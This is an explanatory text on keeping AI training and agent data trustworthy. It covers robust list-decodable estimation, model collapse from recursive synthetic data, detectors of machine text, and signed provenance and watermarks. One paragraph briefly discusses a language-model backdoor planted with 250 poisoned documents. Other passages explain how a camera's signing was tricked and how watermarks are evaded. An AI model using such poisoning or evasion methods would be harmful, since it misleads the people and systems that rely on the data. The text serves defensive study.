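Suppose a forecasting system has to estimate a river's average level from 1,000 readings. Only 200 are genuine, so the good share, $\alpha$, is 0.2. The genuine readings lie around 2.4 metres, with a typical spread of 0.3 metres. Forgers supplied the rest in four batches of 200, centred around 1, 4, 6 and 8 metres with the same spread. The average of all 1,000 readings is 4.28 metres and the median is about 4, and both are wrong. All five batches look equally plausible, so no method could pick the genuine one from these numbers alone.

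A method can return all five averages, one of which is right. Charikar and colleagues call this approach *list-decodable learning*. The list can't get much longer, because each average needs about 200 readings to support it and there are only 1,000. If the forgers put all 800 of their readings at 8 metres, they get one false average on the list instead of four. If they put them close to 2.4 metres, the forged readings blend in but shift the estimate only a little.

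Their algorithm begins by giving every data point its own estimate and requiring all the estimates to stay within a small region. Points that stretch this region in some direction stand out, and the algorithm removes them as outliers. It then sorts the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the procedure on each one, and returns one answer per cluster. For an average, the theorem guarantees a list of $m$ answers $\hat\mu_1,\dots,\hat\mu_m$ such that

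$$m\le\left\lfloor\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\alpha}\right\rfloor\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{j}\lVert\hat\mu_j-\mu\rVert\le C\,S\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}}$$

$\mu$ is the true average, and $S$ is the typical distance of the genuine points from it, measured in the direction where they vary most. $C$ is a constant the theorem doesn't specify. The number $\varepsilon$, which can be at most 1/2, sets the trade-off between a short list and a small error. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee is as follows.

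| Genuine share $\alpha$ | Most answers on the list | Largest error of the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.3 × $CS$ |
| 20% | 5 | 10.7 × $CS$ |
| 2% | 55 | 48 × $CS$ |

For the river, $S$ is 0.3 metres, so the error could be 3.2 metres even if $C$ were only 1. That bound is useless for a single river level, and separating the five batches by eye would work much better in this easy case. The theorem is useful when each record contains many numbers. If a record held 10,000 readings, each with a spread of 0.3 metres, a typical genuine record would be about 30 metres from the average, with the differences combined across all the readings. Given enough records, the best answer on the list would still be within about 3.2 metres times $C$ of that average, because the bound doesn't grow with the number of readings.

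Someone still has to choose an answer, and nothing in the list shows which one is right. Charikar and colleagues show that a small amount of verified data is enough to choose, in what they call the *semi-verified* model. If a hydrologist reads the gauge herself and gets 2.5 metres, the answer of 2.4 fits and the others are all at least five spreads away. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 55 needs roughly two and a half times as many as a list of five. *Knowledge-Based Trust* also used trusted reference data, but to give the method better starting values, and with no such guarantee.

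The guarantee depends on several assumptions. At least a share $\alpha$ of the data must be genuine, and the user must know a safe value for $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is set to 20% but only 10% of the data is genuine, the right answer may be missing from the list. The genuine points must have limited spread, and there must be enough of them. For averages, a version of the theorem that assumes only limited spread requires at least $d/\alpha$ records, where $d$ is the number of values in each. With $\alpha$ at 20%, river records with 10,000 readings each would require at least 50,000 records. The verified points must come from the same source as the genuine ones. The bad points can be anything, and the forger may even have seen the good ones.

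Later theoretical work has studied the size of the error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, and that a learner that uses trusted points to choose from such a list inherits its error.

None of this would have stopped the attack that used 250 poisoned documents. More than 99.99% of the training text was clean, so the theorem's first condition was easily met. But the version that returns a short list applies to problems where the error has a single lowest point and rises steadily away from it, as it does for an average, and training a large language model is not such a problem. The theorem also limits the overall error of an estimate, while a backdoor barely changes a model's behaviour except when the trigger phrase appears.

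An agent that searches the open web will rarely know $\alpha$ either. For a question about an invented disease, $\alpha$ is zero, so every answer on the list is false. Verified data could reveal this only if someone had checked whether the disease exists.

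## Machine-written text in training data: model collapse and selection by verifiers

A training set can become less grounded in genuine observation even when nobody is trying to poison it. Language models now write or edit a large part of the text on the web, and crawlers collect that text, which developers then use to train new models. A crawler cannot easily distinguish unlabelled machine-written text from a person's account of something that happened.

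### How rare cases disappear

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this loop, in which each model learns from text that the previous model wrote. Over the generations, the models reflect the original data less and less accurately, which the researchers call *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output varies much less than the original data and may hardly resemble it.

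The main cause of model collapse is ordinary sampling. Suppose one river record in a thousand describes a flood caused by an ice jam, and a model learns the frequency of every kind of record exactly. If it writes 1,000 records to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions an ice jam. In that case, the successor's training data contains no evidence that ice jams happen, and no later generation can recover that information. If the loop runs long enough without new real data, only one kind of record remains. Even a kind that made up 30% of the original data has a 70% chance of disappearing.

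We can calculate the loss for a simple case. Suppose the river's level follows a bell curve with an average of 2.4 metres and a typical spread of 0.3 metres. Each generation draws $n$ readings from the previous curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes those readings most probable. This method measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the readings as the true average is. The variance (the square of the spread) therefore comes out slightly too low on average:

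$$\mathbb E[\hat\sigma^2_{t}]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=100$, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, so about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) remains after 100 generations. If the average level hasn't changed, the model then produces high water much less often than the river does.

| Reading | In the real river | In the model at 37% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.7 metres | 1 in 6 | 1 in 20 |
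| Above 3.0 metres | 1 in 44 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Above 3.3 metres | 1 in 740 | 1 in 2.8 million |

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias in the variance estimate but does not prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved their theorem for this corrected version. The expected variance stays constant because a few runs with very large variance keep the average up, but the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. With 100 readings per generation, half of all runs would have less than about 36% of the variance left after 100 generations.

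The researchers also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. Performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points when later generations saw no original text, but only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of it.

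Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model described a church as both 18th-century and dating from the late 19th century. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Besides losing information, collapsing models therefore produce text that the original model would never have written. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes how fluency and factual accuracy diverge in such models, so fluent text is not evidence that the content has survived.

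### Adding to real data instead of replacing it

The main objection to the early collapse experiments is that developers seldom throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two methods, replacing the data at each generation and accumulating it so that the real data and all earlier machine output stay in the training set.

They proved how much this matters for linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy examples. In their setting, $d$ is the number of input variables, $\sigma^2$ is the noise, and each of $n$ generations adds $T$ examples. The expected errors are

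$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n\qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}$$

When data accumulate, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the training set when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fitted rule by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. These $1/i^2$ terms never sum to more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

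| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column shows that a larger training set slows the damage but does not stop it. Keeping the original data limits the error.

Experiments with neural networks mostly gave the same result. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with model-written ones made each generation worse, while adding the new stories to the old ones kept the error steady or lowered it slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment shows that later models can stay close to a starting dataset, whatever its quality.

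With images of faces, the error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Accumulation may therefore not preserve less common features, even when it prevents a general breakdown.

### Bounded error is not progress

After 100 generations of accumulation, the regression model has 100 times as much data as the first one, but its error is 63% higher. With that much real data, its error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of the first model's. The synthetic examples did little harm, but they added no information about the world because they all derived from the original observations.

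Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made a related point with a different model. They assumed that a fixed share $p_2$ of the training data follows a rule that differs from the real one. Given enough data, this leaves an extra error of about

$$\zeta\approx p_2^2\,\operatorname{tr}\Delta$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Delta$ measures the gap between the two rules. The learner ends up with a weighted average of both, so it is off by $p_2$ times the gap, and its squared error is $p_2^2$ times the squared gap. More data cannot reduce this error unless the synthetic share falls towards zero.

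The paper warns that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. That is correct in this model, but at 1% the remaining error is only 0.01% of what purely synthetic data would leave, compared with 9% when 30% of the data is synthetic. The warning matters most for developers who have already removed other sources of error, or whose synthetic data is badly wrong.

The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, because the error had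 risen, but Gerstgrasser's team took the same curve as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid several of the predicted catastrophes by keeping their current practices, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral in this dispute, though their count of definitions doesn't depend on which side they take.

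Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly narrowed down the conditions for preventing collapse. For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse almost surely, where the earlier proof covered only the average. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation works only if certain regularity conditions hold. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), increasing the sample size with each generation can also prevent collapse, but the size must grow faster if the estimation method is biased. A little fresh data may not be enough, since *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of a common type of image generator, found that errors still built up when 10% of each round's data was new and real.

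Researchers broadly agree that training only on the previous model's output leads to collapse, and that keeping the real data usually prevents the most severe effects. They have not settled how much rare material survives in large models, because most proofs concern simple models and most experiments use small ones.

### How good a verifier has to be

A developer can also check machine-written items and keep only the good ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues, from a theoretical analysis and three experiments, that an imperfect verifier, or "decent selector", is enough to prevent collapse. In one experiment, the language model Llama-2 selected from its own output, and a model trained on the selection did better than the original. But a model trained on mathematics did not improve when it used a search procedure to choose among its own answers.

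Simple arithmetic shows how good a verifier has to be. Suppose a generator labels examples yes or no and is right with probability $p$. The verifier accepts a correct label with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. The share of correct labels among those it accepts is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If the remaining errors are random, a learner with enough examples can still find the right rule as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. The verifier therefore has to accept correct labels more than $(1-p)/p$ times as often as wrong ones. The last column below is for a mediocre verifier that accepts 80% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7.

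| Generator is right | Ratio the verifier must exceed | Correct labels after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 80% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 64% |
| 20% | 4 | 40% |

The same verifier is good enough for the second generator but not the third, so how good a verifier must be depends on how bad the generator is.

The calculation also depends on the errors being random. If the verifier always accepts one kind of mistake, that mistake stays in the data however many examples the learner gets. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies such biased verifiers in repeated training and finds that the benefit depends on the amount of synthetic data and the verifier's bias and selectivity.

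### Cheap checks for code, none for yesterday's river level

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer regardless of who or what wrote it. A proof checker verifies each line of a formal proof, and a developer can run a program against a set of tests. A program may pass incomplete tests and still be wrong, but the tests measure what it does rather than how convincing it looks. A generator that is right once in a hundred attempts can still supply good training data, because testing filters out nearly all of the other 99 with little computation.

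Suppose instead that a model writes, "The gauge read 2.41 metres at six this morning." A verifier can't determine whether this is true by analysing the sentence, and it can't go back to take the six o'clock reading. It needs a separate record, such as the agency's log or a reading from a second gauge downstream. For most statements about the world, no such record exists, or finding it takes much more work than generating the sentence.

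Developers can have another language model judge whether the statement is plausible. But this check accepts fabricated statements that sound ordinary and rejects true ones that are unusual, as the grounding penalty did with the freak flood, and using it repeatedly speeds up collapse. Suppose each generation in the bell-curve example discards readings more than two standard deviations from the current average and fits the next curve to 100 of the rest. The filter removes fewer than 5% of readings each time, but after ten generations the expected variance is only about 7% of its original value, compared with 90% without the filter. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* also mentions work showing that biased selection can accelerate collapse.

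### A quarter of crawlable pages

How much this matters in practice depends on how much machine-written text crawlers collect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current estimate. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

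| Pages in August 2026 | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites with the highest PageRank | 11.6% |
| Sites with the lowest PageRank | 27.5% |

Nearly four fifths of the growth came from the less-linked sites, such as small businesses and personal pages. A crawler that favoured well-linked sites would therefore collect less machine-written text, though not necessarily more accurate text.

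These figures cover all pages in a snapshot, old and new, so the share among newly written pages is probably higher. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of new English articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The share varies widely between sites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) mentions estimates of about 40% for Medium and Quora, and more than 5% for new English Wikipedia articles. None of these figures cover short posts or pages behind a login, which Common Crawl's text sample leaves out.

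### How well detectors separate the two

Detectors of machine-written text make too many errors for Visokay and colleagues to have simply counted the pages that one flagged. They used Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and machine text, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They also ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on smaller samples for comparison.

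| Machine text caught | Open Pangram | Binoculars | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, fully machine-written | 72% | 73% | about 87% |
| English, written jointly by people and models | 94% | 34% | – |
| Other languages | 36% | 15% | 71% |

The 87% is calculated from how often Pangram 4 missed texts that Open Pangram caught and how often it missed texts that Open Pangram also missed. The first and last rows rely largely on text from models of around 2023, so detectors may do better or worse on text from current models. The middle row comes from 258 essays and scientific texts in which a current model had typically produced about three quarters of the words, so it provides little evidence about human texts that a model has only polished.

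To measure false alarms, the researchers used snapshots from before 2022, when almost nobody published machine-written text. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, but it is priced by the word, so running it on a crawl of billions of pages would be expensive.

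The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate because it comes from the same company as Open Pangram and tends to miss the same texts, so including both would have counted some evidence twice.

### What a filter leaves behind

Even a good detector leaves some machine text in the data. Suppose 30% of pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human pages. Out of 1,000 pages:

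| | Machine-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Discarded | 270 | 35 | 305 |
| Kept | 30 | 665 | 695 |

Machine text makes up 30 of the 695 remaining pages, or 4.3%, and the filter has removed 5% of the human text. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, cutting the share of machine text from 30% to 4.3% reduces the extra error by a factor of almost 50, provided the machine-written pages the filter misses are no worse than those it catches. But the share never reaches zero, and it rises again as the web fills with machine text.

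The result is worse with the rates measured for Open Pangram on English pages. If 32.8% of pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages, about 12.5% of the pages left after removing the flagged ones are machine-written.

Filters discard some kinds of human-written pages more often than others. Open Pangram has a high false-alarm rate on bilingual pages, so filtering with it would remove a lot of text from communities that use two languages, and some of that text may describe things that few other pages cover. Filtering could therefore cause some of the loss of rare cases that it is meant to prevent. Someone who plants pages can also reword them until they pass a detector.

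### Sorting by author is not sorting by truth

A detector estimates who wrote a text, not whether it is true. Thomas Germain's page about the hot-dog contest would be false even if he had typed every word himself. If a hydrologist reads a gauge and then asks a language model to tidy up her report, her figures are still genuine observations, but a detector may well flag the report. The 24% estimate includes both such edited pages and pages that a model invented entirely.

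We can extend the example of 1,000 pages by assuming, with made-up rates, that 10% of human pages and 15% of machine pages contain a serious false claim. Before filtering, 115 pages are false, or 11.5%. The filter removes 44 of these along with 261 sound pages, which leaves 71 false pages out of 695, or 10.2%. An agent reading the remaining pages would therefore encounter false claims nearly as often as before. The filter would help more if machine pages were much less accurate than human ones, but the detector can't show whether they are.

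A detector's result for a single text is also weak evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as machine-written. The author denies using AI, and there has been no conclusive finding. Watermarks that a generator adds to its own text could give stronger evidence of where a text came from, but they wouldn't show whether it is true.

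### Archives from before 2022

Shumailov and colleagues expected early collectors of web text to have a lasting advantage, because they have data from before language models were widely used. But Common Crawl has published its snapshots since 2008, so much of this text is available to anyone. Keeping it in a growing training set can help prevent collapse, as keeping the original data did in the accumulation experiments, and it contains rare material that later models might otherwise lose. Developers can also use it to measure how often a detector wrongly flags real web pages as machine-written, instead of relying on a tidy benchmark.

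An archive only helps if it holds the text itself and not, like LAION-5B, just a list of web addresses.

Human authorship also does not make old text more truthful. Shumailov and colleagues point out that content farms and troll farms misled search engines long before language models existed, and the false report of United Airlines' second bankruptcy also predates them. Some pages from before 2022 may be machine-written, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed, but Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages, which suggests that there are very few.

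An archive also cannot cover anything that happened after it was collected. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would contain no information about later medicines, laws or floods. New facts have to come from new observations, and an agent that uses them has to find out who made them and how.

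## Signed origin records and watermarks: what Content Credentials can prove to a machine

A camera can attach a signed record to each photograph as it takes it, which can help an agent find out who made the observation. The record can contain the time, the camera model and the photographer's name, and a program can check whether anyone has changed the record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, software companies and news organisations, publishes the main standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. Image generators can attach the same kind of record to declare that a picture is synthetic. Some image and text generators also hide a watermark, a faint statistical pattern, in the output itself.

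Detectors of machine-written text have to guess a text's origin from its style. A signature or watermark can be much stronger evidence because someone added it deliberately, but it only helps with content that has one.

### How software checks a signed photograph

The standard combines hashes, the codes that reveal any change to a file, with digital signatures and certificates. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. A *certificate* is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular camera, company or person.

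Suppose a river agency photographs its gauge every morning with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records several *assertions*, such as the time, its model and a hash of the image. It lists the hashes of these assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the assertions, claim and signature together a *manifest*. An agent that downloads the photograph can run the following checks, roughly in the order C2PA lists them.

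| Check | What the software does | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Find the manifest | Looks for the latest manifest in the file | The file has no record, which leaves its origin open |
| Verify the signature | Tests the signature on the claim with the signer's public key | Somebody changed the claim, or another key signed it |
| Follow the certificate | Traces it from one issuer to the next until it reaches an authority on a trust list | Nobody the agent trusts vouches for the signer |
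| Check time and revocation | Confirms that the certificate was valid at signing and that its issuer has not withdrawn it | The signer's key no longer counts as evidence |
| Compare the assertions | Recomputes their hashes and compares them with the claim | Somebody changed an entry, such as the time |
| Read the edit history | Checks the manifests of earlier versions and of any pictures that went into this one | Part of the history is missing or altered |
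| Compare the image | Recomputes the image's hash | Somebody changed the picture after signing |

The edit history lets people change an image openly and keep the record of its origin. If the agency crops the photograph in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest, signs it with its own key and links it to the camera's manifest. If someone crops it in a program that doesn't support the standard, the old manifest may survive, but the hash in it no longer matches the image.

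When every check succeeds, the agent can conclude that the holder of a certain key signed this content and that nobody has changed it since. The content may still be misleading. If driftwood has jammed the gauge's float, for example, the camera will sign an authentic photograph of an incorrect water level. The agent also has to read the assertions, because a synthetic image can carry a signature as valid as a photograph's.

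A signed history also helps an agent avoid counting copies as corroboration. If pictures on ten websites all lead back to one manifest from one camera, the agent can count them as one observation without having to infer the copying from shared errors. This works only if the websites kept the manifest.

### A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon (2025) added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described how the photographer Adam Horshack had bypassed them.

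Horshack had two Z6III cameras and had turned on the signing feature in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera. That camera's multiple-exposure mode merges two frames into one picture. He chose the graphic as the first frame and took the second with the lens cap on. His overlay setting kept the brighter of the two frames at each point, so merging in the black frame left only the graphic visible. The camera signed the merged picture, and the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, accepted it.

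The fault occurred when the camera signed a file containing a picture from somewhere else. Horshack had not broken the cryptography, so the hash matched, the signature was genuine and Nikon's certificate was valid.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that he then used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and passed it through the same mode. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the image.

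Nikon suspended the service, then emailed registered users to say it would revoke every certificate it had issued since the launch. *Revocation* means withdrawing a certificate before it expires. Nikon told users that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Genuine photographs lost their proof along with the forged ones, because a checker could not tell which pictures had gone through the faulty mode.

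Revocation protects an agent only if its software checks for it. According to PetaPixel, the available checking tools skipped this step by default, so Horshack's forgeries continued to pass until he turned the revocation check on. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise, noted that other checking sites were still accepting the falsified images. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to change the default.

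Even after the suspension, cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate.

An agent built on the default settings in September 2025 would therefore have accepted the flying pug as a Nikon photograph. Its developers could have prevented this by turning on the revocation check. They would also need to repeat the check on stored pictures, since a picture that passed on 1 September would have failed by the end of the month. Stored journal articles need repeated checks too, since they can be retracted after an agent saves them.

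### Photographing a screen

A forger can get a valid signature without a faulty camera by displaying an invented picture on a good screen and photographing it with a camera that signs its photos. Horshack could have done this with his graphic instead of using a trick.

No software update can fix this the way Nikon could fix its multiple-exposure mode, because the camera worked correctly. Its sensor recorded real light, and the manifest lists the correct time and camera model. The picture is a genuine observation of a screen, but it becomes fabricated data when someone presents it as an observation of a river.

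Reflections, visible pixels or a flat subject may reveal that a photograph was taken of a screen. Horshack's pug image had none of these flaws because it was a direct copy of the file, so the camera's fault was more useful to a forger than photographing a screen would have been. A camera could also measure depth and include the measurement in the signed record. That would expose a flat screen but not a staged scene, such as a gauge board standing in a tank that someone has filled with water to the level they wanted.

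So an agent still has to compare the picture with other evidence. A signed photograph of high water is more convincing if a second gauge downstream also rose, and less so if there has been no rain for a month.

### How an image watermark works

Content Credentials are easy to lose because they are metadata, stored in the file beside the content. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, point out that people often strip such metadata by accident and that removing it on purpose is trivial. Their system, which Google uses, puts a watermark in the image itself.

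SynthID-Image has two parts that its developers train together. An encoder, $f$, takes a finished image $x$ and makes small changes to its pixels. A decoder, $g$, examines an image and judges whether the mark is present. During training, a random edit $\tau$, such as cropping or compression, comes between the two:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

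Here $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term grows when the decoder misses a mark, and the second grows when it finds one in an unmarked image. The function $d$ measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and $\varepsilon$ limits that difference. A larger $\varepsilon$ would make the mark easier to detect after editing but also easier to see.

To judge how visible the watermark was, the developers showed each other marked and unmarked versions side by side. They usually aimed for people to pick the marked one about half the time, no better than guessing. Simple logos, black-and-white pictures and images with little structure are the hardest to mark because they have less detail to hide the changes in.

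The watermark can also contain a short code, for example to identify which model made the image. A longer code is harder to keep both invisible and readable after editing, so a watermark can't replace the detailed history in a manifest.

The decoder produces a score, and its operator sets the threshold for counting an image as marked. A lower threshold misses fewer marks but flags more unmarked images. In their main comparison, Gowal and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked images were flagged. At that setting, according to PPC Land, a version of the system for outside partners detected 99.72% of marked images in a benchmark with 30 kinds of editing. These are the developers' own results, and they cover ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and rotation, not determined attempts to remove the mark.

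At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a crawler that checked a billion unmarked images would flag a million of them as watermarked. Gowal and colleagues predict that software will run the decoder at large scale and far more often than the encoder, including on images collected from the web for training.

### Watermarks in text

Google DeepMind (2024) extended SynthID to text in its Gemini assistant. A text watermark influences the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust.

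One text watermarking scheme, simpler than Google's, uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves. When several words would fit, the generator tends to choose one from the first half. Ordinary text takes about 50% of its tokens from that half; suppose watermarked text takes 65%. A detector with the key counts these tokens and flags the text if there are too many.

The table below uses the lowest threshold that flags at most one unmarked text in a thousand. The last column assumes that someone without the key has replaced half the tokens.

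| Length of text | First-half tokens needed for an alarm | Marked texts detected | Detected after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 37 | 12% | 1% |
| 200 tokens | 123 | 87% | 14% |
| 1,000 tokens | 550 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, which give the detector too little to count, and in rewritten texts, where the pattern is weaker. For a text of 200 tokens, lowering the detection threshold from 123 to 112 would catch about 69% of rewritten watermarked texts instead of 14%, but it would also flag about 5% of unmarked texts instead of less than 0.1%.

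The scheme also needs words that the generator can swap without changing the meaning. In "The gauge read 2.41 metres at six", the generator could replace "read" with "showed", but it could not change the number without changing the claim.

### Why an absent watermark proves little

A detector detects only the marks it was trained to find. Suppose an agent checks a million images with a detector that has the accuracy reported for SynthID. 20,000 of the images come from a generator that adds the mark, 200,000 from generators that don't, and 780,000 are photographs.

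The detector finds the mark in about 19,944 of the marked images and raises 980 false alarms. When it detects a mark, it has a 95% chance of being right. When it detects none, the chance that the image is synthetic falls only from 22% to 20.4%, because nearly all the remaining synthetic images never had the mark. A forger can choose a generator that doesn't add the mark, or run an open model on his own computer, where he can usually leave out the marking step.

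Forgers may also attack the watermark directly, by trying to remove it from a synthetic image or add it to a real photograph. A watermark added to a real photograph could make an agent discard a genuine observation, so the agent shouldn't treat the mark as certain proof either. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks difficult.

One defence is to limit access to the detector, because an attacker with unlimited access could keep altering an image until the detector stopped finding the mark. When the paper appeared in October 2025, only trusted testers could use Google's verification service. This restriction protects the watermark, but it also shuts out agents that would benefit from checking for it.

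### Coverage in 2026

Leica released the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023, and Google added them to the Pixel 10's camera in 2025. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system for two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II (Canon, 2026). The system issues certificates, adds trusted time stamps and preserves the record after the picture leaves the camera. These are a few recent models, so an agent that accepted only signed photographs would have to reject almost all existing photographs.

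In 2024, OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its AI-generated images. Google puts its own watermark on all the images its services generate, and by October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

A picture can still lose its record between the generator and the agent. A website that resizes an uploaded picture may save the new copy without its metadata, and a screenshot doesn't copy the original's metadata. How often this happens varies between platforms, and Gowal and colleagues give no rate. A registry can keep a copy of the manifest, and software can then find it using a fingerprint of the picture. The fingerprint has the same weakness against attackers as a perceptual hash, and the lookup works only for pictures that someone has registered.

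Plain text can't hold metadata at all. A publisher can sign a whole document, but a sentence copied from it arrives without the signature.

Numbers are even harder to watermark, because a watermark has to change the content slightly, and changing the digits in a table of measurements would corrupt the data. A sensor can sign its readings instead, as a camera signs photographs. The agency's gauge could sign "2.41 metres, six o'clock", and the agent could check that the number came from that gauge. But the agent could not tell from the signature whether the float was jammed or someone was holding it up by hand.

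A publisher can sign one hash of a whole dataset and describe where its contents came from. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a security guide that relies largely on advice from companies, recommends checking documents with hashes, signatures and certificates. It also lists citation counts and institutional affiliation as signs that a source is trustworthy. Those signs would have favoured the MIT student's paper on new materials, so they are much weaker evidence than a signature from whoever took the measurements.

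Basic records about datasets are often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and traced their sources, creators and licences. It found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. In 2024 the group examined 14,000 web domains behind common training sets and found that many well-maintained sites had recently begun to forbid crawlers from using their pages. These audits help developers find out where a dataset came from and whether they may use it, but they do not test whether its entries are fabricated.

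### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark much of the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible.

The obligation has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, gives providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, to label them for human readers. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

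Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (European Commission). Around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The code generally requires two kinds of marking, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets all the legal criteria. The IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata.

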